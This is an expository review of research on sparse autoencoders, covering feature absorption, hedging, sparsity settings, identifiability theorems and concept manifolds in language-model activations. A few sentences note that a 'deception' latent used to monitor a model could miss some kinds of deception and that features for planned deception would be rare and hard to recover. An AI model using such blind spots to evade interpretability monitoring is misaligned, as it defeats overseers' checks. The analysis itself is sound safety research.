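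They couldn't test every combination of latents, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity. Adding a GPT-2 latent to the smaller SAE usually lowered the error if its closest match there had a cosine below 0.7. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the cut-off was 0.4. By the GPT-2 cut-off, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest. When they compared SAEs of the same size, only 6% of latents fell below the cut-off, so chance differences between training runs explain little of the 43%.

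One of the 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity above about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher where this latent was active than where it was not, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Copying all the latents below the cut-off into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

A search of the smaller atlas for "make sure" would therefore find nothing, even though GPT-2 evidently represents something about the phrase. The error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, with roughly 40 latents active per token throughout. Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete only by comparing it with a larger one, so it cannot show that the largest dictionary is complete.

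To deal with the reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues linked similar latents across the two SAEs and swapped each linked group as a whole. Nearly every swap reduced the number of active latents, so the larger dictionary represented much the same information more sparsely. In some groups, one latent in the small SAE corresponded to two in the large one, as feature splitting predicts. In others, one latent in the large SAE resembled several in the small one, which splitting cannot explain. This looks more like the merging of "blue" and "square" into "blue square".

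### Taking a latent apart

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, instead of on activations, to see whether the latents of a large SAE are combinations. The first SAE was trained on GPT-2 and has 49,152 latents. The second, which they call a "meta-SAE", reconstructs each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The parts of the Einstein latent include "scientist", "famous person", astronomy, electricity, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

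GPT-4o-mini could usually identify a latent from the descriptions of its parts alone, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time (chance is 20%). The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

The meta-SAE shows that many directions in a large dictionary are, to a good extent, sums of simpler directions that a person can also interpret. GPT-2 may still represent Einstein as a unit, because the meta-latents account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and the rest may include something specific to Einstein. Changing the meta-SAE's own size or sparsity might also produce different parts.

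A more basic problem is that the decomposition ignores what later layers do. Suppose a neuron in a later layer receives three parts, each at strength 1, and fires only if their total exceeds 2.5. It fires only when all three are present, so for that neuron the combination is the unit. To investigate whether GPT-2 treats Einstein this way, one could change the parts separately inside the model and check whether the effects simply add up.

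### How "lion" can absorb "starts with L"

Feature splitting can be harmless. If a "starts with L" latent splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, the two together still cover all the L words, and a reader can easily see what has happened. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified a more troublesome variant called feature absorption. A latent can appear to mean "starts with L" but fail to fire on a few L words, such as "lion", because more specific latents fire on those words instead.

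It happens because it makes the code sparser at no cost to reconstruction. Let u be the model's direction for "starts with L" and v its direction for "lion", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Ignoring everything else about the words, "lamp" produces the activation u and "lion" produces u + v. Here are two SAEs that could encode them:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
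| Encoder rows | u and v | u − v and v |
| Decoder directions | u and v | u and u + v |
| Code for "lamp" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "lion" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction of "lion" | u + v | u + v |
| L0 on "lion" | 2 | 1 |

In the second SAE, the first latent's encoder row gives (u − v)·(u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion", so the "starts with L" latent does not fire. The second latent supplies both directions. Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the second SAE, despite its exception for "lion".

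Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (full). The encoder row for "starts with L" becomes u − δv and the decoder direction for "lion" becomes v + δu. If p is the probability of "lion" and q that of any other L word, the expected L1 penalty from the two latents is proportional to p(2 − δ) + q, which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the merged direction grow longer than one. In an SAE that fixes the length at one, the merged latent has to fire at √2 (about 1.41) to produce u + v, which still gives a smaller L1 penalty than two latents firing at 1 each. The follow-up post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that in an SAE trained on artificial data of this kind, the merged latent fired at 1.42 and the main latent did not fire.

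A real case in a Gemma Scope SAE prompted this work. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations). That is about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first subtracted the "starts with S" component from its direction, removing what was left had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the word's first letter from a latent whose label would suggest only the word "short".

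They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and those they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely silent and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption can also be partial. In the artificial data, if the strength of the broad concept varied a little, its latent fired at 0.20 where it should have fired at 1, and stopped firing when the concept was weaker.

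Spelling is a convenient test because everyone knows which words start with S. There is no similar list of correct answers for a concept like deception, and a dashboard that shows where a latent fires doesn't show the cases it missed. Someone using a "deception" latent to monitor a model could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

Absorption may also explain part of the Einstein result. "Einstein" starts with a capital E, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the direction for "starts with a capital E" to the Einstein latent, and a meta-SAE would then find it there. In that case, the latent is a mixture because of the sparsity penalty, and the decomposition is weak evidence about whether the model has a separate unit for Einstein.

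### Too few latents, or too few at once

Absorption is less of a problem in smaller dictionaries, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for all the concepts tends to mix correlated concepts in one latent.

Suppose that the SAE in the example has room for only one latent, with the same encoder and decoder direction and no sparsity penalty. "Lion" makes up 10% of the tokens and other L words 30%. If the latent's direction is exactly u, it reconstructs the other L words perfectly but misses v on every "lion", for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction to about 0.96u + 0.29v lowers the average error, and so the loss, to about 0.07, but the latent then adds a little "lion" to its reconstruction of every L word.

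Hedging therefore comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Hedging also requires only that two concepts be correlated, not that one imply the other. If the correlation is negative, the latent for one concept acquires a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. As controls, they continued training a copy without the additions and subtracted the movement along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. In one SAE they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute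 used in such links. Before the addition, its direction had included some of the narrower concept.

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training their small inner dictionaries to reconstruct the input on their own, but hedging is worst in small dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues got better scores on several benchmarks by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the two errors partly cancelled. They don't expect any single weighting to remove both errors.

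A dictionary can also have enough latents but use too few of them on each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to choose the incorrect dictionary.

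When L0 is too low, better training would not find the correct dictionary, because that dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved it away from that solution. Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. SAEs that started with too high an L0 recovered when it was lowered to the right value during training, but those that started too low never fully recovered.

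Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it using the average absolute cosine between pairs of the dictionary's latents. Latents that contain pieces of the same concepts overlap more, so a high average suggests that the latents mix concepts. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of over 100 tasks, small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers when L0 was near 200. Many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, so their latents may well mix concepts.

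An L0 of 200 may not suit every purpose. In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma Scope at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one, and they suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Raising L0 may also make the dictionary less reproducible, since Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from two different seeds agree less when more latents are active at once. The idea of a correct L0 also assumes that the model has a definite list of features, as the artificial data does by construction.

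### How much training data

Reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether an SAE has had enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They measured reconstruction by "loss recovered", a score of how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means as well as with the original activations, and 0 means no better than with the activations set to zero. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the score was on average only 0.007 below the reference after 5 million tokens, and 0.002 below after 25 million.

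The latents took much longer to settle. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the reference SAE under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree.

| Training tokens | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | Pythia 160M, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% | 1% | 2% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% | 9% | 8% |
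| 50 million | 29% | 47% | 18% | 15% |

Stopping at 25 million tokens because the reconstruction had nearly converged would therefore produce an atlas in which most entries differ from those of the longer run. Still, the SAEs trained on less data learned something related. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents, although the directions were usually not close. Such loose matches don't guarantee a common meaning. In one pair with a middling similarity, the latent from the shorter run was labelled as medical topics, and its counterpart as mathematical expressions and code.

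A lack of data does not explain the whole shortfall from 100%, because even two long runs with different seeds would not match perfectly. The percentages may also be too high, because the two SAEs in each pair may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Neither point affects the upward trend, which held for every model and design in the table.

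Training on more data will not necessarily make two dictionaries converge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge on the same latents as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. If several different dictionaries are equally good, even unlimited data would not determine which one a training run finds.

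An SAE's latents also depend on which activations it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen for variety, in which each new activation is as far as possible from those already chosen. With the varied samples, labels better predicted when the latents fired in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse. The varied samples contained unusually large activations, so they did not represent the model's ordinary activity.

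### Which text

An SAE learns only from the activations a model produces on the text that researchers run through it. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text that the model itself generates, about 100 million tokens for most models, so that the dictionary doesn't depend on an outside dataset. But models also receive text that they would rarely write, such as a user's attempt to trick them, and their own samples may produce few of the activations that such text causes.

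Another option is to train the SAE on text suited to the question. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, examines the "refusal direction" in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that researchers can use this direction to control whether a chat model refuses a request. An SAE trained on the Pile, a large collection of web text and other documents, could not reconstruct the direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was too broad and worked less well than the direction itself for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on the same model's activations over chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more useful refusal latents.

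The study covers one small model and one direction, and it compares dictionaries on a task that favors chat data. Training on specialist text, such as biology papers, might similarly help with specialist questions. But a very narrow dataset could leave an SAE with more latents than concepts to learn, and the spare latents could end up representing combinations like "blue square".

The first SAE failed even though it had been trained on the right model. The refusal direction was present in the activations, but the atlas either lacked the relevant concepts or scattered them across many latents. The researchers could tell that something was missing only because another method had already found the direction. For a behaviour that nobody has already located, the same gap would look like evidence that the model has no such feature.

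## When does sparsity determine a unique set of features?

An SAE's loss function favours sparse codes, so the hope of a single atlas rests partly on sparsity leaving only one good answer. It can easily leave two. Take a dictionary for two neurons with three latents, whose directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and suppose that the activation is (2, 1). Two codes reproduce it exactly:

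| Code | Sum | Active latents (L0) | Total strength (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2d₁ + d₂ | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0, √2) | d₁ + √2 d₃ | 2 | about 2.41 |

Both codes have the same L0, so if an SAE only limits the number of active latents, as a TopK SAE does, its sparsity constraint doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty favours the second code, as it would for every activation with two positive coordinates, because replacing equal amounts of d₁ and d₂ with d₃ always lowers the L1 norm. If the model stores separate concepts along d₁ and d₂, the penalty favours the wrong code whenever those concepts occur together.

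The ambiguity disappears if only one latent may be active at a time, since the three directions lie along different lines. More generally, suppose two codes with at most k active latents each decode to the same point. Their difference uses at most 2k latents and decodes to zero. Codes are therefore unique as long as no 2k latents in the dictionary can cancel each other out. Three directions in a plane can always cancel, so codes with two active latents are not always unique in this example. In a layer with 768 dimensions and k = 64, it is enough that every set of 128 latents is linearly independent, which is possible because 128 is less than 768.

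### Why two dictionaries can differ

Some differences between trained SAEs are harmless, such as the order of the latents or, if an SAE allows negative codes, their sign. The features are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them up to order and sign.

Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The SAE has two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. Suppose that one latent fires at strength 1 on both features and has the decoder direction (½, ½), while the other never fires. The squared error is ½ for each feature, although using one latent per feature would give no error. Changing only the active latent's encoder, or only its decoder, doesn't reduce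 the error, and the silent latent gets no training signal to start firing. Runs with different starting weights can end up at different poor solutions of this kind, which also explains why resetting dead latents helps.

In one of Tang and colleagues' tests on artificial data, an SAE reached almost zero reconstruction error, yet none of its latents matched any of the four true features. Better optimisation would therefore not solve every problem of this sort. However, they considered only inputs with a single feature, and inputs with overlapping features would rule out some of these false solutions.

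Finally, an SAE's encoder may be too simple to find the best code even when the dictionary is right. In the two-neuron example, the L1 penalty favours a code in which the strength of d₃ is √2 times the smaller coordinate, but the encoder's fixed weights cannot pick out the smaller coordinate for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that a one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code if the latents outnumber the dimensions of the activation. This is a worst-case result, and such an encoder may still recover most of the codes that occur in practice.

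*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data that replaced the SAE's encoder with a solver that improves its code over many steps, while keeping the SAE's dictionary fixed. The results were still worse than those of a method that used the same solver but learned its own dictionary. The SAE's dictionary was therefore the limiting factor by that stage, though a weak encoder during training may have made it poor.

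### What the classical theorems require

Mathematicians studied dictionary learning long before SAEs existed, and some of their theorems guarantee a unique dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt one of these to show that if two dictionaries both have unique codes with k active latents, and both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied collection of activations, they must be the same up to the order and scaling of their latents. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions because it fixes k and minimises reconstruction error.

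The collection in the theorem contains k·C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. For 16,384 latents and k = 20, the setting of the paper's Pythia SAEs, that is about 10¹³³ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples. TopK SAEs with exactly the right number of latents and the right k recovered the features from only 50,000, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Exact reconstruction is the harder condition to meet, because SAEs trained on real models always leave some error.

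Other proofs rely on assumptions about the data instead. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE recovers the true features if they are extremely sparse, but that some of them shrink or vanish at lower sparsity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the best dictionaries for data that need not come from sparse features. Such data still have a best dictionary, so finding one is not evidence that the model has a definite list of features.

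### Stable dictionaries, unstable codes

Most comparisons between training runs look only at the dictionaries. Someone who consults an atlas also relies on the codes, which determine the entries that apply to a given token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability for both. An SAE is nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce dictionaries D and D′ and encoders f and f′ such that

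‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every activation x. Here Π reorders the latents and flips signs where necessary, and the two ε's are small tolerances. The definition doesn't mention true features, so researchers can test it on a real model, where nobody knows what the true features are. Nelson and colleagues call this kind of stability a "bare minimum".

They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary in which k latents lie along perpendicular axes and two more lie at an angle in the plane of the last two axes. The two extra latents can produce any point in that plane, and so can the two latents along its axes. So for every accurate encoder, another is equally accurate but activates different latents. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and this one is extreme because all of its latents fit into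 k dimensions. At k = 40, a dictionary that reconstructs a 768-dimensional layer well is very unlikely to have all its latents in 40 dimensions.

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues turn to a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The restricted isometry property requires decoding to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code z. When δ is small, the length changes little, so the decoder directions of any small group of latents must be nearly perpendicular. The two-neuron dictionary fails this condition because the difference between its two codes for (2, 1) is (1, 1, −√2), which has a squared length of 4 but decodes to zero.

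Nobody can check this condition for every group of latents, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than 10⁹⁶ groups of 40. For a pair of activations in the data, the approximate version requires the inequality only for combinations of latents that are active in at least one of the two codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs satisfy this version and reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε, their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that goes to zero as ε does. The proof also assumes that latents occur in varied combinations and that their strengths vary freely. When they later formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

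They then modified the TopK SAE in three stages. AbsTopK keeps the k largest entries by absolute value, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The "identifiable SAE", or iSAE, adds a penalty for violating the approximate condition. The last variant, iSAE-ME, also has an encoder that refines its code over five steps. The table compares runs with different seeds, on artificial data and on Pythia 160M. "Dictionary" is the average cosine similarity of matched latents. "Codes" measures the overlap in active latents as the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

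| Design | Artificial: dictionary | Artificial: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

Two ordinary TopK SAEs with 40 active latents and an overlap of 0.40 agree on about 23 of the 40 for a typical Pythia token, even though their dictionaries look quite similar. AbsTopK raises this to about 31. The other two changes, which the theory recommends, make the codes on Pythia less stable than AbsTopK alone. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty helped, but the new encoder also hurt.

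On Pythia, the design with the best reconstruction is therefore the least repeatable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs get stuck in different local optima. The theorem does little to rule this out, because its guarantee becomes tight only as the reconstruction error approaches zero. These SAEs fail to reconstruct about 15% to 18% of the squared length of a typical activation.

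### Tying latents to the data

Another way to make runs agree is to restrict where latents may point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. To save computation, they average over 32,000 cluster centres instead of over all the activations, and a relaxed version allows each direction to deviate slightly:

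D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the cluster centres, W contains the weights, and Λ is the deviation. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary TopK SAE (89.3% against 89.5%). Fel and colleagues tested only image models.

Some of this agreement comes from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so any two runs with the same cluster centres start from the same dictionary. Restricting the directions can also exclude the correct one. Suppose a model has a direction u for some concept, but the concept appears only with one of two others, so the activations are u + v and u + w. Every weighted average of these contains some v or w, and only the deviation term could bring a latent closer to u alone.

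Fel and colleagues tested correctness as well as repeatability. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and looked for a latent that fired exactly when a given object was present. The relaxed version reached an accuracy of 0.94 on DINOv2 activations, compared with 0.81 for the TopK SAE. But the more stable method was not always the more accurate one. Convex matrix factorisation, an older method, was even more stable, at 0.93, yet explained only 55% of the variance. It scored 0.76 on the collages, below the TopK SAE, even though the TopK dictionaries barely agreed from run to run.

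### The case for one true set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case so far that a model can have one true set of features. They start from a postulate. For every input x, the model's representation is

f(x) = A z(x)

where A contains M directions and z(x) gives their strengths, which are never negative and of which at most K are above zero. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every combination v of up to 2K of them. Peng and colleagues call these directions and their strengths atomic.

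Now suppose that a rival dictionary satisfies the same kind of condition and also reproduces every representation exactly. If the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, the rival cannot manage with fewer than K active latents. If it has fewer than M latents in total, it must sometimes use at least 2K at once. If it has exactly M latents and uses at most K, it is the same dictionary in a different order. So one cannot shorten the list of features slightly by making the codes slightly longer. (The theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary with spare latents that is no sparser.)

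Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M, and their reconstructions are inexact. The "recovery principle" covers this case. It says that a dictionary of m latents, trained with the right sparsity and close enough to the lowest possible loss, contains every atom i whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Here T(m) is the summed frequency of all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary captures rarer atoms. Roughly, this is because merging two concepts is inefficient once they often occur apart. A dictionary with one entry for "tree beside a sidewalk" needs a second entry to describe a tree alone, and those two entries could instead be "tree" and "sidewalk".

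A version of this claim for hierarchical concepts is that a sufficiently large SAE has latents for both a broad concept and the narrower ones under it. On this account, feature splitting is a temporary stage as SAEs get larger. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent learns a blend of all three. An SAE with two learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent fires on all pets. An SAE with three can learn the atoms separately if enough latents can be active at once.

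### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, increasing k from 32 to 128 along the way. One prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. They used a one-to-one matching and a cosine threshold of 0.7:

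| Latents | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Matched after changing only the seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs persist through five larger dictionaries. The share is much lower at 32,768 latents, even though there are only two larger SAEs to persist through. The number of persistent latents still grows with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as the recovery principle predicts. More frequent latents were also more likely to persist. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, ranking by frequency alone placed a persistent latent above a non-persistent one at least 80% of the time.

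The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Between pairs of five text collections, 26% to 59% of SAE latents matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the median match was 1% and the highest was 15%. Some of the collections overlap (one contains all the others), which may account for the higher match rates. But two pairs had no dataset in common, and at least 26% of their latents still matched.

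The last prediction is about hierarchies. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and ranks of the biological classification. On average, detection at every level was best in the two largest SAE sizes. One Gemini latent for words that start with "a" shows the predicted dip and recovery. It fired on 96% of "ab" words in the 512-latent SAE, while its counterparts fired on 24% at 2,048 latents and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller SAEs k = 128, so it may have come from too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary.

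### What the theorems assume

Peng and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, so any doubt concerns the assumptions. The uniqueness theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together, at freely varying strengths. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, if a colour and a shape always have equal strengths, the nine merged latents reproduce every activation exactly and are a valid, sparser alternative to the six simple ones. The theorem excludes this alternative by assuming that the ratio of the strengths varies. It also assumes that every pair of atoms occurs, including two colours on a single shape.

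The hierarchical version doesn't require narrow concepts to occur without their broad ones, but it proves less. It guarantees latents that fire on nearly the right inputs, but it doesn't determine their directions. It also rules out absorption by assuming that a narrow concept can be stronger than its broad one. When a "lion" latent absorbs "starts with L", the "starts with L" latent keeps its original strength minus some multiple of the strength of "lion". Absorption is exact only if this difference is never negative. If "lion" is never stronger than "starts with L", absorption remains both exact and sparser, and the theorem doesn't apply.

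Whether language models meet these conditions has to be tested empirically, and embedding models are a favourable case. An embedding has to summarise a text's content for comparison with other texts, so a short list of topics and properties may describe it well. A language model's activations also contain intermediate results from predicting the next token, and there is less reason to expect those to form a sparse list of concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Embeddings are also the model's final output, with no later layers to process them, so these experiments cannot show whether a model uses the atoms to compute anything.

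The successful predictions do not uniquely support the atomic theory either. Training would probably find frequent patterns repeatedly, because they reduce the loss most, even if the rarer part of the representation had no unique decomposition. Principal component analysis is a weak baseline because its directions must be perpendicular and depend heavily on which texts are most common. The theory is also hard to refute with latents that don't persist, since they can be explained as blends that a larger SAE or a better k would separate. A sharper test would be to predict in advance how many latents should persist at each SAE size.

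### A persistent subset is not a complete list

Even if the atomic theory is right, the persistent latents are a list of common features. The recovery principle's guarantee extends to rarer features only slowly as the SAE grows. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², and take C = 1 for simplicity. The tail T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so for an SAE of size m, the guarantee covers only the √m most common atoms. That is 64 atoms for 4,096 latents and about 360 for 131,072, and covering the thousandth atom would take a million latents. Simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share, and Peng and colleagues think that stronger theorems are possible. But nobody knows M, and there is no larger SAE to check the largest one against. A feature that is active only when a model plans to deceive someone would presumably be among the rare ones.

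### Repeatable and true

The theory also explains why agreement between runs cannot show whether features are real. If the loss favours a "starts with L" latent that doesn't activate on "lion", better training will produce the same exception every time. Song and colleagues' experiment with spare latents showed that disagreement between runs is also inconclusive.

For the point (2, 1), a rule that chooses the code with the smaller L1 sum always gives d₁ + √2 d₃, in which d₂ is inactive. But suppose a neuron in the next layer reads only the second coordinate, so that it responds to this activation along d₂. Even if every training run agreed on the chosen code, a reader of the atlas would wrongly conclude that the concept the neuron is using is absent.

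## What if a concept is not a single direction?

An ordinary SAE gives each latent one direction, so a single atlas entry can describe a concept only if one direction represents it. The months of the year are a poor fit because they form a cycle, with December next to January, while a direction only runs from less to more. Language models seem to arrange such concepts along curves and surfaces, which researchers call concept manifolds.

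In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in one value, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and examined the last token's activation in layer 19. Principal component analysis showed the days of the week on a circle, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. To check whether the model uses these shapes, they averaged the activations for neighbouring values and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. For temperatures, the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "nice" to "burning" changed smoothly along the path. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found that moving an activation around the circle of days or months in Mistral 7B changed which day or month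 the model predicted.

Smoothness alone is weak evidence, since a network's output changes gradually with almost any gradual change to its activations. The fact that the words change in the right order is stronger evidence. It is still unclear whether the shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense, and Bhalla and colleagues call their own use of the word "partly convention" and "partly hope".

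An SAE can represent a circle. One number, the angle, specifies a position on the circle, but the circle lies in a plane, and a few latents can cover a plane. The problem is that many different sets of latents can cover it equally well.

### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on. Latents cannot have negative strengths, so two of them can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, and covering the whole plane takes at least three. One SAE learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which point at January, May and September. Another learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, so they point at March, July and November. The table shows how each SAE represents three of the months.

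| Month | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| January | January 1 | March 1, November 1 |
| March | January 1, May 1 | March 1 |
| May | May 1 | March 1, July 1 |

Both dictionaries can reproduce all twelve months exactly with at most two active latents, though a real SAE's encoder could only approximate some of these codes. Their average L0 and L1 over the whole year are equal, so their loss is the same. But the nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, every latent is an orphan, and a comparison would find no overlap between the two SAEs, although they describe the same plane. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, which gives each concept one direction, excludes both dictionaries by assumption, because the three directions in each add up to zero.

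### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear picture of activations to an "additive mixture of manifolds":

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts i that are present

Here mᵢ is a position on the manifold of concept i, and fᵢ turns that position into a vector of activations. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual sum of directions. They offer it as a working model and don't claim that it holds for networks.

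An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. More exactly, if the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the group S may have at most k latents, and for every point x on the manifold

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in S

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold between them with little overlap, as twelve latents for the twelve months would. In dilution, several overlapping latents fire at each point, the active set changes gradually along the curve, and the total far exceeds k.

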